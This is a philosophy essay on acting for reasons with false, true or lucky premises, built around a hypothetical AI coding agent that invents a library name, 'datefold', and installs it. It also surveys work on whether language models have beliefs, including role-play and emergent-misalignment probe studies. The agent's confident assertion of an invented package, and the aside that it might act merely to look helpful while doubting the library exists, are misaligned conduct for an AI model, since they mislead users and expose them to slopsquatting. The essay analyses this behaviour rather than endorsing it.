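Propositionalists hold that the agent has the same reason for installing datefold in the true, false and lucky cases, namely that datefold reads dates from spreadsheets. A developer could therefore identify the agent's reason without knowing whether the library exists.

The agent's reason is true in both cases, but the explanation of the command can still differ. Singh holds that when people get things right, the fact they act on often also explains their action. If I walk faster because I am late, my being late explains why I think I am late, which explains why I walk faster. In the true case, what datefold does explains what its documentation says, which explains why the agent wrote its premise and then issued the command. In the lucky case, the agent made up the name, so facts about the library did not influence what it wrote and do not help to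 explain the command.

John Hyman offers a way to reconcile this with the idea that agents must know the facts they act on. In *Acting for reasons* (2011), a reply to Dancy, he distinguishes two senses of "reason", a premise from which someone acts and a fact that guides her. A premise can be false, and she need not even believe it, but a fact can guide her only if she knows it. The agent acts from the same premise in all three cases, but the fact about datefold can guide it only in the true case. This distinction makes part of the dispute about false reasons verbal, though philosophers can still disagree about which sense matters when we explain or judge actions.

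### What an incident report could say

Suppose a developer has to write a report on the false case, and is choosing between three sentences:

1. The agent ran the install command because datefold reads dates from spreadsheets.
2. The agent's reason for running the install command was that datefold reads dates from spreadsheets.
3. The agent ran the install command because it believed that datefold reads dates from spreadsheets.

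On the usual view of "because", sentence 1 commits the developer to the premise, and since the premise is false, so is the sentence. Comesaña and McGrath think that "because" may only presuppose the premise when it introduces someone's reason, but most readers would still conclude from sentence 1 that datefold works. Sentence 3 doesn't commit the developer to the premise, and all sides can accept it as an explanation.

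The two views disagree about sentence 2. Factualists hold that it commits the developer to the premise and is false. Propositionalists hold that it is true but will mislead readers who don't know that the library was invented. The developer could prevent this by adding that the agent had made up the name. A propositionalist would then have no complaint, but Alvarez would still want "apparent reason" in place of "reason". Both could accept a report that the agent acted on the false premise that datefold reads dates from spreadsheets.

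## Views on which true and false premises give different kinds of reason

Factualists and propositionalists disagree about whether a false premise can be a reason, but both look for a single account of what reasons are. Supporters of a disjunctive view hold instead that an agent acts for a reason whether the premise is true or false, but that the two cases involve different types of reason.

Hornsby reaches this view by comparing how two groups of philosophers use the word "reason". In ethics, a reason is usually a fact that favours an action, such as the fact that the dog needs a walk. In the philosophy of mind, giving someone's reason usually means saying what she believes. Hornsby calls reasons given by stating a fact "F-type" and reasons given by saying what someone believes "B-type". We need both notions because someone can have one type of reason without the other. If a neighbour has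 just walked your dog without telling you, you have a B-type reason to take it to the common but no F-type reason.

A B-type reason is normally what the agent believes, not her state of believing it, as with the woman who calls the police. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore counts Hornsby as a propositionalist. Most propositionalists describe the agent's reason the same way whether its premise is true or false. But Hornsby thinks that a person who acts on a fact does something that a person with a false belief cannot do.

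### Sam's reason for going to Beech Street

In Hornsby's main example of a B-type reason, Sam has arranged to meet Ann at a café. Ann told him that the café is on Beech Street, but it isn't. When she realises her mistake, she tries to reach him, because she expects him to set off for Beech Street. There is no F-type reason for Sam to go there, since Ann will be somewhere else. Hornsby thinks that he still has a reason to go, and that Ann assumes this when she works out what he will do.

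A factualist could reply that Sam's belief explains his walk without being a reason for which he walks. Hornsby gives two arguments against this. One is that an onlooker who does not know where the café is can tell us Sam's reason by telling us what Sam believes. The other is that Sam's belief does not explain his walk in the way a structural flaw explains the collapse of a bridge, since the bridge had no reason to collapse. Some beliefs do explain what people do in this way. A man may blush because he believes a woman has noticed him, but he has no reason to blush.

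Alvarez answers both arguments. The onlooker knows which consideration moved Sam, but the dispute is over whether that consideration is a reason. A factualist can also distinguish Sam from the bridge, because Sam acts on an apparent reason and bridges do not act on reasons of any kind. These answers convincingly show that the story about Sam is compatible with factualism, but they do not show that Hornsby describes it wrongly.

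Alvarez's complaint that false reasons would make "reason" stand for two different sorts of thing applies here too. Hornsby accepts that there are two types but thinks that one depends on the other. Sam has a B-type reason because Ann's being on Beech Street would have been an F-type reason to go there. Similarly, we call both people and diets healthy, and a healthy diet is one that helps to make people healthy, so the word has two uses without being confusingly ambiguous. *Are Reasons Like Shampoo* gives a more sceptical defence. It compares reasons with three-in-one shampoos, which do each of their jobs at the expense of the others. It argues that no single thing can do everything philosophers want from a reason for action, and that disjunctive accounts cannot unify reasons any better than their rivals. If that is right, the lack of unity is not a special problem for Hornsby.

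Hornsby and Alvarez disagree less here than they seem to. Both hold that Sam's belief makes sense of his walk because what he believes would favour the walk if it were true. They differ over whether to call what he believes a reason. The disjunctive view adds more to the debate when the agent's belief is true.

### Beldan's mixed view

Beldan (2013), in *A Defence of Anti-Psychologism About Reasons*, divides the cases differently. When someone acts on a true belief, her reason is the fact itself, but when she acts on a false belief, her reason is her believing it, which is a mental state. If the café were on Beech Street, Sam's reason would be that Ann is there. Since it isn't, his reason is his believing that she is. Beldan therefore agrees with factualists about true beliefs and with supporters of psychologism about false ones.

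Beldan draws on John McDowell's work on perception and knowledge to answer a possible objection, that this view switches between the other two just to avoid the difficulties of each. Suppose that a cashier appears to have a mind. I cannot tell from my own experience whether he has one or only behaves as if he did. But on Beldan's reading of McDowell, my belief that he has one differs in content and standing between the two cases, because the world helps to fix both the content and the standing. If true and false beliefs differ in this way, it is not arbitrary to explain actions based on true beliefs differently from actions based on false ones.

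Beldan also argues from what people need to hear when they wonder why someone is doing something. If you wonder why I am going to the shop, I can tell you that we have run out of onions. But if Sue knows that it won't rain and wonders why Jim has taken his umbrella, she needs to hear that he thinks it will. This is true, but it concerns explanatory reasons, and factualists and propositionalists can both accept it.

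The mixed view also has the odd implication that a person's reason can change without their noticing anything. If the airline delays Rodrigo's aunt's flight without his knowing, his reason for believing that she will be ready at 5.30 would change from a fact about her flight to a state of his mind. Factualists can at least say that the same consideration moves him before and after the delay.

It is also unclear what Beldan should say about a belief that is true by chance. As stated, the view depends only on whether the belief is true, so an agent with such a belief would act for a fact. But Beldan justifies the view by saying that people with true beliefs stand in the right relation to the facts, and adds that they can act for the right reasons only if they know what those reasons are. An agent whose belief is true by chance does not stand in that relation to the facts.

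### Acting in the light of a fact

Hornsby considers a simple account on which someone acts for an F-type reason if they act on a belief and what they believe is in fact a reason for the action. A new version of the skating example is a counterexample. Edmund's normally reliable friend wants to keep him away from the middle of the pond, and so tells him that the ice there is thin, with no idea whether it is. Edmund believes this and keeps to the edge. The ice in the middle happens to be thin, so his belief is true. Thin ice is also a good reason to keep to the edge, but the state of the ice had nothing to do with what he did.

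Hyman's gambler, who bets on the horse Pegasus because of a hunch, is in a similar position. His case alone wouldn't show much, because his lack of evidence could explain why he wasn't guided by the fact that Pegasus would win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a case in which the evidence is good. A person glances at a clock that shows five o'clock and leaves for an appointment. It is five o'clock, but the clock has stopped. She would also have left if it had been half past four, so she was not guided by the fact that it was five.

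Hyman, Hornsby and McDowell conclude that a person acts in the light of a fact only if she knows it. McDowell argues that she cannot respond rationally to a fact she does not know. The clock and pond cases support this conclusion, because most philosophers accept that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. But in these cases, the time also did not affect what the clock showed, and the ice did not affect what the friend said. Perhaps this missing connection, rather than the lack of knowledge, is why the agents did not act in the light of the facts.

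Dustin Locke uses a well-known example to separate knowing a fact from being guided by it. A man drives through countryside full of fake barns, façades that look exactly like barns from the road. By chance he looks at the only real one. Many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn, since he could so easily have been looking at a fake. But Locke argues that if he then drives towards it, he may be guided by the fact that it is a barn. Locke proposes replacing the knowledge requirement with the requirement that the fact help to explain why the agent believes it. The real barn helps to explain the driver's belief, but the time does not help to explain the belief of the woman who looked at the clock.

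Cunningham's *Knowledgeably Responding to Reasons* defends the knowledge requirement with a parallel case. Gordon is at a party with about a dozen glasses on the bar. One contains gin and tonic, and the others contain a mixture that looks just like it. He happens to pick the real one, but he could easily have picked a fake by the same reasoning and been unable to tell the difference. Cunningham takes this as a strong reason to doubt that Gordon drinks because the glass contains gin and tonic. If Locke replies that this sort of luck is harmless, he will find it harder to explain why it should prevent Gordon from knowing what is in the glass.

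This is a good reply, because Locke's example works only if luck prevents the driver from knowing but doesn't prevent the fact from guiding him. Some philosophers think the driver does know he is looking at a barn, and if they are right, the example is not a counterexample. But the reply doesn't show that Locke is wrong, because a fact might guide someone on one occasion even if he couldn't count on it to do so again.

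Cunningham's objections to Locke's own requirement are stronger. Billy packs a suitcase because he has a flight tomorrow. He knows about the flight because he remembers booking it, but a flight that has not happened yet cannot explain what he believes today. He also takes a bus to Main Street because all the town's coffee houses are there. He inferred this from the coffee houses he has seen, and the general fact did not produce his belief. If Locke required only that the belief be explained by facts that make it probable, Edmund would meet the requirement too, since what a normally reliable friend says is probably true.

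### One kind of explanation or two

In *The Formulation of Disjunctivism about ϕ-ing for a Reason*, Cunningham accepts that people can act in the light of a fact only if they know it, but rejects Hornsby's inference that true and false premises therefore explain actions in different ways. Two explanations can cite different things and still work in the same way, as when we explain a tree's fall by a gust of wind and a man's numb face by an anaesthetic. Similarly, someone could hold that knowledge explains an action only by making something appear to be so, as a false belief also does. Cunningham thinks the disjunctive view needs a different argument, and bases one on a person who knows a fact and acts because she believes it, but does not act in response to it.

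Phillips (2021), in *From the agent's point of view*, sets out the case against the disjunctive view. Whenever someone acts because something is true, she also acts because she believes it, but people often act on false beliefs. This suggests that the belief explains the action better than the fact does. The coding agent would have issued its command whether or not datefold existed, as long as it believed it did, so citing the library's existence seems to add an irrelevant detail to the explanation.

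Phillips does not treat this argument as conclusive, and its force depends on what needs explaining. The agent's belief may be enough to explain a single command. But if an agent installs hundreds of libraries for different jobs and nearly all of them are suitable, explaining this success requires mentioning not only its beliefs but also that it usually knows what the libraries do. This gives knowledge a role in explanation, though it doesn't show that each command has a special kind of explanation.

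### The lucky case

In the lucky case, a suitable library exists, so there is an F-type reason to install it. According to Hornsby, the agent does not act for that reason, because it does not know that the library exists. It acts only for a B-type reason, as in the false case. Hornsby treats hallucinations in people similarly. Maja, looking for a lost rabbit, runs towards a place where she hallucinates one. Even if a rabbit happened to be there, she would not be acting on a fact.

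An example from Phillips is closer to what happens in the model. Liz needs a Jersey cow and goes to the market at Hereford, which has Jerseys. But her friend had told her about Jerseys in Hertford, and she later mixed up the two towns. The cows at Hereford played no part in bringing her there, just as the real library played no part in leading the agent to its name.

The agent therefore fails Locke's test as well as Hornsby's, so we can settle the lucky case without deciding the barn case. A factualist who accepts Alvarez's original account must still say that the agent acted for a reason, because its belief was true. This is hard to accept, since the library's existence made no difference to what the agent did. It is a good argument for requiring more than truth, even if less than knowledge.

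The match may not be pure chance, since the library's author may have followed the same naming conventions that led the model to invent the name. One event can explain both a fact and someone's knowledge of it, as Billy's booking explains both his flight and his belief about it. But the booking made the flight very likely, whereas naming conventions make many other names equally plausible. They are therefore a poor guide to which names belong to real packages, and a worse one to what those packages do.

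### Looking the library up first

Now suppose that the agent makes up the name but looks it up before installing anything. It finds datefold in the registry and reads in the documentation that the library gets dates from spreadsheets. If the documentation is accurate and its writers knew the library, the agent now knows its premise, even though the name began as a guess.

The agent may still fail to act on what it knows. To test this, a researcher could replace the documentation with a version that describes a different function and see whether the agent installs the library anyway. If it does, the knowledge it gained from the lookup had no effect on its command, as when a person checks the clock after she has already decided to leave.

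An agent that relies on documentation can also be in Edmund's position. Someone might upload code he has never tested and say that it reads dates from spreadsheets, only to attract downloads. If the code happens to do so, the agent has a true premise and reasonable evidence for it, but the description wasn't based on what the code does. The agent could gain knowledge by running the code on a sample spreadsheet and checking the dates.

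### One real name among many invented ones

A model might also have learned about datefold from its documentation but be unreliable about similar libraries. It nearly always makes up a name when asked for a library that reads currencies, addresses or measurements from spreadsheets, but when asked about dates it gives the one real name it has learned. This case resembles that of the driver among the fake barns. The model passes Locke's test because the documentation helps to explain its answer, but it gives made-up names just as confidently.

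Whether the parallel holds depends on how the model would answer the question about dates if asked again. If it would name datefold every time, however the user worded the request, then its mistakes about other libraries seem no more relevant to whether it knows the answer than a schoolboy's mistakes about other capitals are to whether he knows that Paris is the capital of France. The driver's position is worse, because he would have mistaken a fake barn for a real one if he had looked at one a moment earlier.

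Suppose that in ten attempts the model gives the name datefold once and nine different invented names. Having seen the documentation may have made the real name more likely, so the fact partly explains the one correct answer. But the model could easily have given a false answer to the same question. This is much closer to Gordon choosing among the glasses, and it is natural to say that the model does not know the name.

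If a model's internal signal for familiar names is strong for datefold and weak for the invented names, the model has some ability to tell them apart, which the driver and Gordon lack. If the signal is equally strong for both, the parallel with the barns is closer. Consistent answers alone can't show which is the case, because a model may produce the same invented name every time.

### Invented names that become real

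Slopsquatting depends on this kind of repetition, but the agent's premise is still false. Suppose instead that a programmer notices that models keep producing the name datefold, writes a library that does what they expect and registers it under that name. An older model with no information about this library now has a true premise.

The match here is no coincidence, unlike in the cases of the horse and the stopped clock, because the programmer made the library fit what the models wrote. But the agent still doesn't count as guided by the fact, because the library does not explain its premise. Suppose so many people went to Beech Street by mistake that someone opened a café there. The next person to make the same mistake would find a café, but he would not have known it was there. So a belief can be true for some reason other than chance and still not be knowledge.

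People sometimes know facts that they themselves bring about. A manager who calls a meeting for noon knows that there will be a meeting at noon, because she knows that her staff will come. The older model has no such evidence. It would if it were truthfully told in its instructions that a programmer checks every package name it produces and promptly writes any missing library. It could then know that datefold would soon exist, even though it had just made up the name.

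A newer model trained on text that includes the library's documentation can learn the name from it. The same sentence about datefold might therefore be false when a model first writes it, true by luck when that model writes it a year later, and an expression of knowledge when the newer model writes it.

### Reliability on similar questions

A model can answer similar questions reliably without knowing the answer to a particular one. Suppose that a model answers 100 questions about package names. It has learned 94 of the names and guesses the other six, getting one right. It scores 95 per cent, but it does not know the answer that it guessed correctly. Reliability on similar questions is also not necessary for knowledge if a model can know the only name that it has learned in an obscure field.

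The result also depends on which questions we count as similar. The same model is right 95 per cent of the time about packages in general, but only one time in six about those it never learned. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it affects any definition of knowledge by reliability alone. For a particular answer, it is better to ask what the answer depends on. With a small model, researchers could train a second copy on the same text but with the library renamed "dateweave" throughout. If the second copy answers "dateweave", the answer depends on the library's name in the training text. If it still answers "datefold", the model was probably following general patterns in names.

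The model can know the name without being able to say where it learned it, just as people know many facts without remembering how they found them out. But it must have learned the name from a source connected with the truth, so an answer copied from a lucky guess on a web forum would not count as knowledge, even if it passed the renaming test.

Hyman's own account of knowledge, as Cunningham describes it, is that to know a fact is to be able to act for the reason that it is so. If this is right, we cannot first establish that a model knows a fact and then infer that it can act in the light of it, because these are the same ability. We would instead have to look at how the model uses the supposed fact across tasks, such as whether it chooses datefold for spreadsheets and something else for scanned letters. But an agent with a detailed false belief would make the same choices until the installation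 failed, so the tests have to include tasks whose results depend on what datefold really does.

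## Whether a language model has what each view requires

So far we have assumed that the coding agent has beliefs and desires. If it had neither, we could still explain why it issued the install command, just as we can explain why a bridge collapses. But the agent might not have acted for a reason at all, even in the true case.

Supporters of psychologism face this problem directly, because a system without beliefs and pro-attitudes has no reasons on Davidson's account. Non-psychologists usually face it too. They can say that the agent's reason is a fact about what the datefold library does, rather than a mental state, but something must connect the agent to that fact, and they usually say that the connection is mental. Alvarez requires belief, for example, while Hornsby and Hyman require knowledge of any fact that guides the agent. Silver, in *Group Action Without Group Minds*, describes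 a consensus that people act on reasons partly because of their mental states, even among philosophers who disagree about what reasons are.

Singh does not require belief. For example, a lawyer might prepare a case on the premise that her client is innocent even if she doubts it. But on Singh's account the agent would still have to represent what it wrote about datefold as favouring the command.

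### Acting for reasons without a mind

Silver himself rejects the consensus. Amazon seems to have had a reason for buying the grocery chain Whole Foods, perhaps that the purchase fitted its strategy of entering the grocery business. Yet many philosophers deny that companies have beliefs. According to the standard causal theory, behaviour is an action only if mental events cause it in the right way, and these events must either constitute the agent's reasons or connect the agent with them. Silver replaces "mental" with "internal". A person's mental states pick out the considerations that bear on what to do and move the person to act on them. Employees can do the same for a company, so the company needs no mind of its own.

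A company must also respond to its reasons. If Amazon's analysts had found that Whole Foods was worth buying only below a certain price, and its owners had insisted on more, Amazon would not have bought it. Silver thinks this kind of dependence makes it appropriate to explain the purchase by citing Amazon's reasons.

A language model has no employees whose minds it can rely on, as a company does. But Silver thinks a company would still act if software worked out its best strategy and issued the directives, and he extends the point to robots whose internal states represent how their behaviour bears on their goals. The coding agent might qualify too, because its context contains the user's request and the sentence about datefold, and its command depends on both. If the user had asked it to extract text from photographs, it would presumably have chosen a different library.

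An account like this must not count too many things as acting for reasons. Silver doubts that termites act for reasons, because he doubts that they represent how their behaviour bears on their goals. An AI agent that writes "datefold reads dates from spreadsheets, so installing it will help" has written a sentence about how its behaviour bears on its goal. However, the sentence might represent something only for its readers, not for the agent.

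Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, discuss this problem for systems that they say arguably lack beliefs and desires. In their invented example, a neural network gives Lucie a credit score of 550, and her bank refuses her a mortgage. Lucie wants to know whether there is a reason for her score, such as her late card payments, or only a huge number of calculations. Cappelen and Dever look for the answer partly outside the network, in how people trained it and what they use it for.

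A program's output may get its meaning from the program's training, and not only from what programmers and users mean by it. Suppose a programmer altered a program that detects skin cancer so that it displayed a murder verdict in place of a cancer warning. It would still be a medical program, because of its training. This argument works well for the agent's words "spreadsheet" and "date", which people used in many ways in its training text. It works less well for the invented name "datefold". That is another reason to treat the agent's premise as the claim that a package with this name exists and does the job.

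Silver's account favours neither psychologism nor non-psychologism. A non-psychologist can say that the agent's reason is the content of its sentence. A supporter of psychologism can say that the reason is the internal state with this content, even if the state isn't mental. Silver notes that if people's reasons are mental states, a group's reasons would be non-mental states that play the same role. His account is most useful to people who think that belief takes more than playing the right role. Functionalists about the mind think that a state with the full role of a belief is a belief, so they may conclude that such an agent has a mind after all.

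### The case for belief

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some language-model agents have beliefs and desires according to most leading theories. Their main examples are agents that Park and colleagues built for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent combines a language model with a written record of its observations, goals and plans. One agent's goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers to plan the party.

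Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that such an agent believes something if its memory contains a sentence to that effect, and desires something if its memory contains a sentence stating that it desires this. The proposal fits several theories of belief:

- Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it were true.
- Interpretationists hold that an agent has whatever beliefs and desires make rational sense of its behaviour.
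- Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor, hold that a belief is an internal state that has a certain content and affects behaviour roughly as common sense expects.

The party planner seems to meet all of these conditions. But Eric Schwitzgebel thinks being a believer partly involves being disposed to have conscious experiences, so on his view an agent that isn't conscious could be at most a borderline case. Some functionalists define belief by its role in human psychology, and their definitions may exclude AI agents because they work so differently from people.

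The proposal makes beliefs easy to find, since anyone can read the agent's memory. It is harder to apply to the coding agent, whose context may also contain claims from web pages that it has rejected, or suggestions it has dropped. A sentence about datefold can be a belief only if the agent relies on it. In Smallville, the surrounding program determines how each kind of sentence is used. In a coding agent that keeps everything in one context, a sentence's use depends mostly on how the model processes the text, so we have to look at the model as well.

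Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models represent the world internally. One of their examples is a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without any description of the rules or the board. The researchers then trained probes, small programs that try to read a feature from a model's internal activity. The probes identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. In another test, the researchers left out of the training data all the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. The model played those games just as well as the others, which memorising past games would not explain.

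An Othello board is much simpler than the world, but the example shows that a model trained only to predict a sequence can learn to represent what the sequence is about. Goldstein and Levinstein also answer an objection based on Grace Helton's view that a believer must be able to change her beliefs in response to evidence. A model's weights stay fixed after training, but the model can still respond to new information in its context, as the coding agent does when it reads an error message and tries another library.

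### Doubts about desire

On Davidson's account, a belief must combine with a pro-attitude to be part of a reason. Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that language models have pro-attitudes. They accept that it seems natural to describe coding agents in terms of goals, since these agents divide a job into smaller tasks, test their code and change their plans when something fails. But they point out that an agent's goals come from a user's prompt, that a new session usually begins with no memory of earlier ones, and that an agent's behaviour depends on training, standing instructions and user requests, which may conflict.

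The first two points are not strong objections to saying that the agent has a motivating reason. An employee can want to finish a task her manager gave her a minute ago, and a person with severe memory loss can still want a drink. Davidson's pro-attitudes include passing whims, so the agent's desire to read the dates need not last beyond the session to count as one.

The third point is more serious, because a small change in wording can greatly change what a model does. If the agent pursued the dates only when the user phrased the request in a certain way, it would be hard to say that it wanted them. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. This would be enough for the datefold example, which takes place in one session. They also suggest that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might underlie the varied behaviour.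 The agent would then have a different desire from the one we assumed. It might install datefold because this would look helpful, even if it had little confidence that the library existed.

Keith Frankish, a philosopher of mind, has proposed a more limited description of language models, on which a model plays a kind of chat game. Its aim is to make suitable conversational moves, and its statements need not express beliefs about their subject matter. If he is right, the agent's reason for issuing the command might be that the command is a suitable next move. That could be true even though datefold does not exist, so the false case might not be an error case.

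Frankish's description suits a chatbot that answers a single question better than it suits an agent that works until a job is done. To compare the descriptions, one could give the agent a choice between a well-known library that no longer reads spreadsheets and an obscure one that does. The well-known library would look more natural in the conversation, so an agent that tested both and kept the obscure one would seem to care whether it got the dates. A defender of the chat game could reply that the suitable move is whichever one works, but then the account would differ little from saying that the agent wants the dates.

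### Predicting many answers from one degree of belief

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well attributing beliefs to a range of models predicts their behaviour. They used 500 cases from each of three fields. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, judge from the transcript of a game of Werewolf whether a certain player was the werewolf, and predict which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

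Smolin and Wilder asked the model 16 questions about each case. In some they asked for a probability, and in others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. They then looked for a single number between 0 and 1 for each case that would predict all of the model's answers. They interpret this number as the model's degree of belief.

A single number could encode almost anything if it could relate to the answers in any way at all, so Smolin and Wilder allowed only simple relationships. For decisions with a stated threshold, their formula amounts to:

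odds of acting = k × (odds of belief ÷ odds at the threshold)^β

The threshold comes from the instructions. For example, it is one in three if the user gives that figure or says that missing a real case is twice as bad as raising a false alarm. The researchers estimate k and β from the model's behaviour. Suppose that k is 1, β is 2 and the model's degree of belief is 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. With a threshold of one in three, or odds of 1 to 2, the odds of acting are (4 ÷ 0.5)² = 64 to 1, so the model almost always acts. With a threshold of 90 per cent, or odds of 9 to 1, they are (4 ÷ 9)², or about 0.2 to 1, so it acts about one time in six.

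The method worked well for the most capable models. The degree of belief that the researchers inferred from one type of answer explained roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the other type. The predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Less capable models scored much lower. Adding a second number for each case did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, the predictions remained accurate for a field and a style of question that the researchers had not used to fit the formula.

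This is good evidence that the best models have something like beliefs in the interpretationist's sense. Even if a model has no lasting opinion about a patient and works out a similar estimate each time it reads the file, a dispositionalist can still say it has a belief, since a belief may just be a reliable disposition to reach and use the same estimate. The experiment provides less evidence about desires, because the instructions specified what the models should aim for. The models were also given the relevant information, whereas the coding agent had to recall the name of a library.

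Researchers could adapt the method to the false case by asking the agent how likely it is that datefold exists, offering it bets on this, and varying how bad a failed installation would be. If a degree of belief of 30 per cent predicted all the agent's answers, its unqualified statement that datefold reads dates from spreadsheets would overstate what it believed.

*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) suggests also checking a model's answers to related questions. It contrasts a robust belief, which fits those answers, with a brittle one, where the model gives the right answer but cannot keep it consistent with related facts. An agent with a robust belief about datefold should give consistent answers about which file formats the library reads and what its main function is called. These answers could all be false, because a model can invent a consistent story. But if the answers changed with every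 attempt, the agent would probably have no settled belief about the library.

### Asserting a name that the model marks as unfamiliar

Claude 3.5 Haiku had internal signals for familiar and unfamiliar names. Suppose that the coding agent has similar signals, and that the one for unfamiliar names is active when it writes about datefold. This would not show that the agent doesn't believe what it writes, because a sign that a name is unfamiliar is not a representation that nothing has that name. People often form beliefs about things with unfamiliar names, as when a pharmacist hands them a medicine they have never heard of.

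The difference is that the pharmacist gives them evidence, and the agent has none. The signal might still make the agent's belief more tentative. But if the signal has no effect on what the agent does, an interpretationist has no reason to mention it, and a representationalist would say it plays no part in the agent's beliefs. The agent could then fully believe in datefold even though its network contained information that should have made it hesitate.

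The install command is weak evidence of belief. Suppose that getting the dates is worth 10 points to the agent and a failed installation loses it 1 point. If p is the probability that datefold works, then trying it is worth 10p − (1 − p), which is positive whenever p is more than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. An agent that thought datefold probably didn't exist could still have a good reason to try the command.

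In that case, the agent's premise might be only that datefold may do the job. If "may" means that the agent can't rule it out, the premise could be true in the false case too, and a factualist could count it as a real reason. Only the sentence that the agent wrote would be false. To find out which premise the agent acts on, a developer could make failure more serious, for example by warning that a failed installation will stop a hospital's booking system. An agent that was sure of datefold would have little reason to change its plan, while one that thought datefold only might work should look the name up first.

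### The model and the characters it plays

A language model may also make a false statement as part of a role. A model playing Charles Darwin can write that an invisible aether carries light waves, but it would be odd to conclude that the model itself believes this. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether playing a character changes what a model internally represents as true.

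The researchers trained probes on 800 true and 800 false statements to detect from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. They then had models play 15 characters from the past, ten historical figures and five typical people of their time. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements the character would have accepted, along with others the character would have rejected. The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

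The researchers also tested the model's behaviour. They put one of the false claims into its previous answer, asked whether it was sure, and added that many experts disagreed. In a separate test, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it.

The table gives the results for Llama from Sturgeon and colleagues. The truth score is 0 for an average false statement and 1 for an average true one. In-character examples trained the model to answer questions as the character would. Character training did this and also taught the model a written account of the character's outlook. The last row is for a model with emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow set of harmful examples had made it behave badly on many other subjects. Its claims were about different subjects from those in the other rows, such as historical atrocities,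 so the comparison is only approximate.

| Training | Rise in truth score of false claims | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character examples | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

A written instruction to play a character made the model identify itself as that character every time, but it hardly changed the model's representation of truth. Training on in-character examples had a similarly small effect. After that training, false claims that the character would have accepted had an average score of 0.43, while truths that the character would have accepted averaged 0.86. The model was much more like an actor than like someone who had come to hold the character's false beliefs, although the role made some difference, since false claims that suited the character scored higher than those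 that did not.

The results for character training are harder to interpret. The model defended its claims about as often as the misaligned model did, but its truth score rose less than half as much. An interpretationist would give more weight to the behaviour and say the model had largely come to believe the claims, while a representationalist might give more weight to the probe and say it had not. However, Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" only as a convenient term and accept that their probes might measure something merely related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Goldstein and Levinstein note that philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether earlier studies had found a real distinction between truth and falsehood inside models.

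A probe can also find information that the model never uses. But Li and others, whom Sturgeon and colleagues cite, changed a model's internal activity along the direction associated with truth, and the model gave more truthful answers. So this kind of representation can affect what a model writes, though the experiment did not test whether it affects which commands an agent issues.

The coding agent has not been told to play a historical figure, but it may still be playing a competent programmer, who would know a suitable library. If a probe gave the agent's sentence about datefold a low truth score, one could say that the programmer believes the sentence and the model does not. This would not settle why the agent issued the command. An actor playing Othello pretends to kill Desdemona because he wants to perform the play, not because of Othello's jealousy. According to psychologism, the programmer's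 belief can be part of the reason for the command only if some real state of the system functions as that belief and helps to cause the command.

Unlike an actor, though, the agent has no obvious life outside the role, and its commands have real effects. If the system consistently plans, acts and corrects itself as a programmer with certain beliefs would, it becomes less useful to say that those beliefs belong only to a character. Smolin and Wilder suggest a way to make the question more precise. They let a model begin to reason about a case, copied the session several times at that point, and compared the copies' degrees of belief. The model's degree of belief changed considerably as it reasoned, so it is sometimes useful to attribute a belief to one session rather than to the model in general. In the datefold example, the session is the natural choice because it contains both the premise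 and the command.

### Explaining AI decisions by giving reasons

Before coding agents became common, philosophers were already arguing about whether AI systems have motivating reasons. They mostly discussed systems that classify things or make recommendations, such as software that ranks job applicants. The field of explainable AI develops methods for making the outputs of such systems understandable, and philosophers disagree about whether these methods can reveal a system's reasons.

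Zerilli argues in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that an explanation can help people judge a decision without describing the underlying calculations. A complete description of a large neural network would be accurate, but nobody could follow it. Zerilli draws on Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A person playing chess against a computer can predict its moves much more easily by assuming it wants to win and knows the rules than by studying its circuits. Zerilli thinks an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires, or something close to it, is often good enough for judging whether a decision is justified, as long as it tracks what the system does.

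Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, start from the problem of responsibility. In their example, a manager named Herbert thinks an applicant named April should stay in the running for a job, but the company's software leaves her out of the top three. Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive. If he doesn't know why the software ranked April as it did, he can't tell whether the mistake is his or the software's, and whatever he decides will be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues conclude that he needs to know the software's motivating reasons.

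They use "motivating reason" to mean information that plays a certain role in producing the system's output. The information can be false, and the system need not be aware of it. They admit that a neural network may have no decision process of the right kind, or one that people cannot discover or understand. But they think a simpler model that behaves similarly can still provide a useful approximation. For instance, if the simpler model shows that a program labelled a picture "wolf" because it contained snow, the user knows something has gone wrong.

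This information is clearly useful, but it is less clear that the snow was the program's reason. The snow may only be an explanatory reason, like Angie's forgetting about the party. The functional definition may not distinguish what explains an output from what the system took to favour it.

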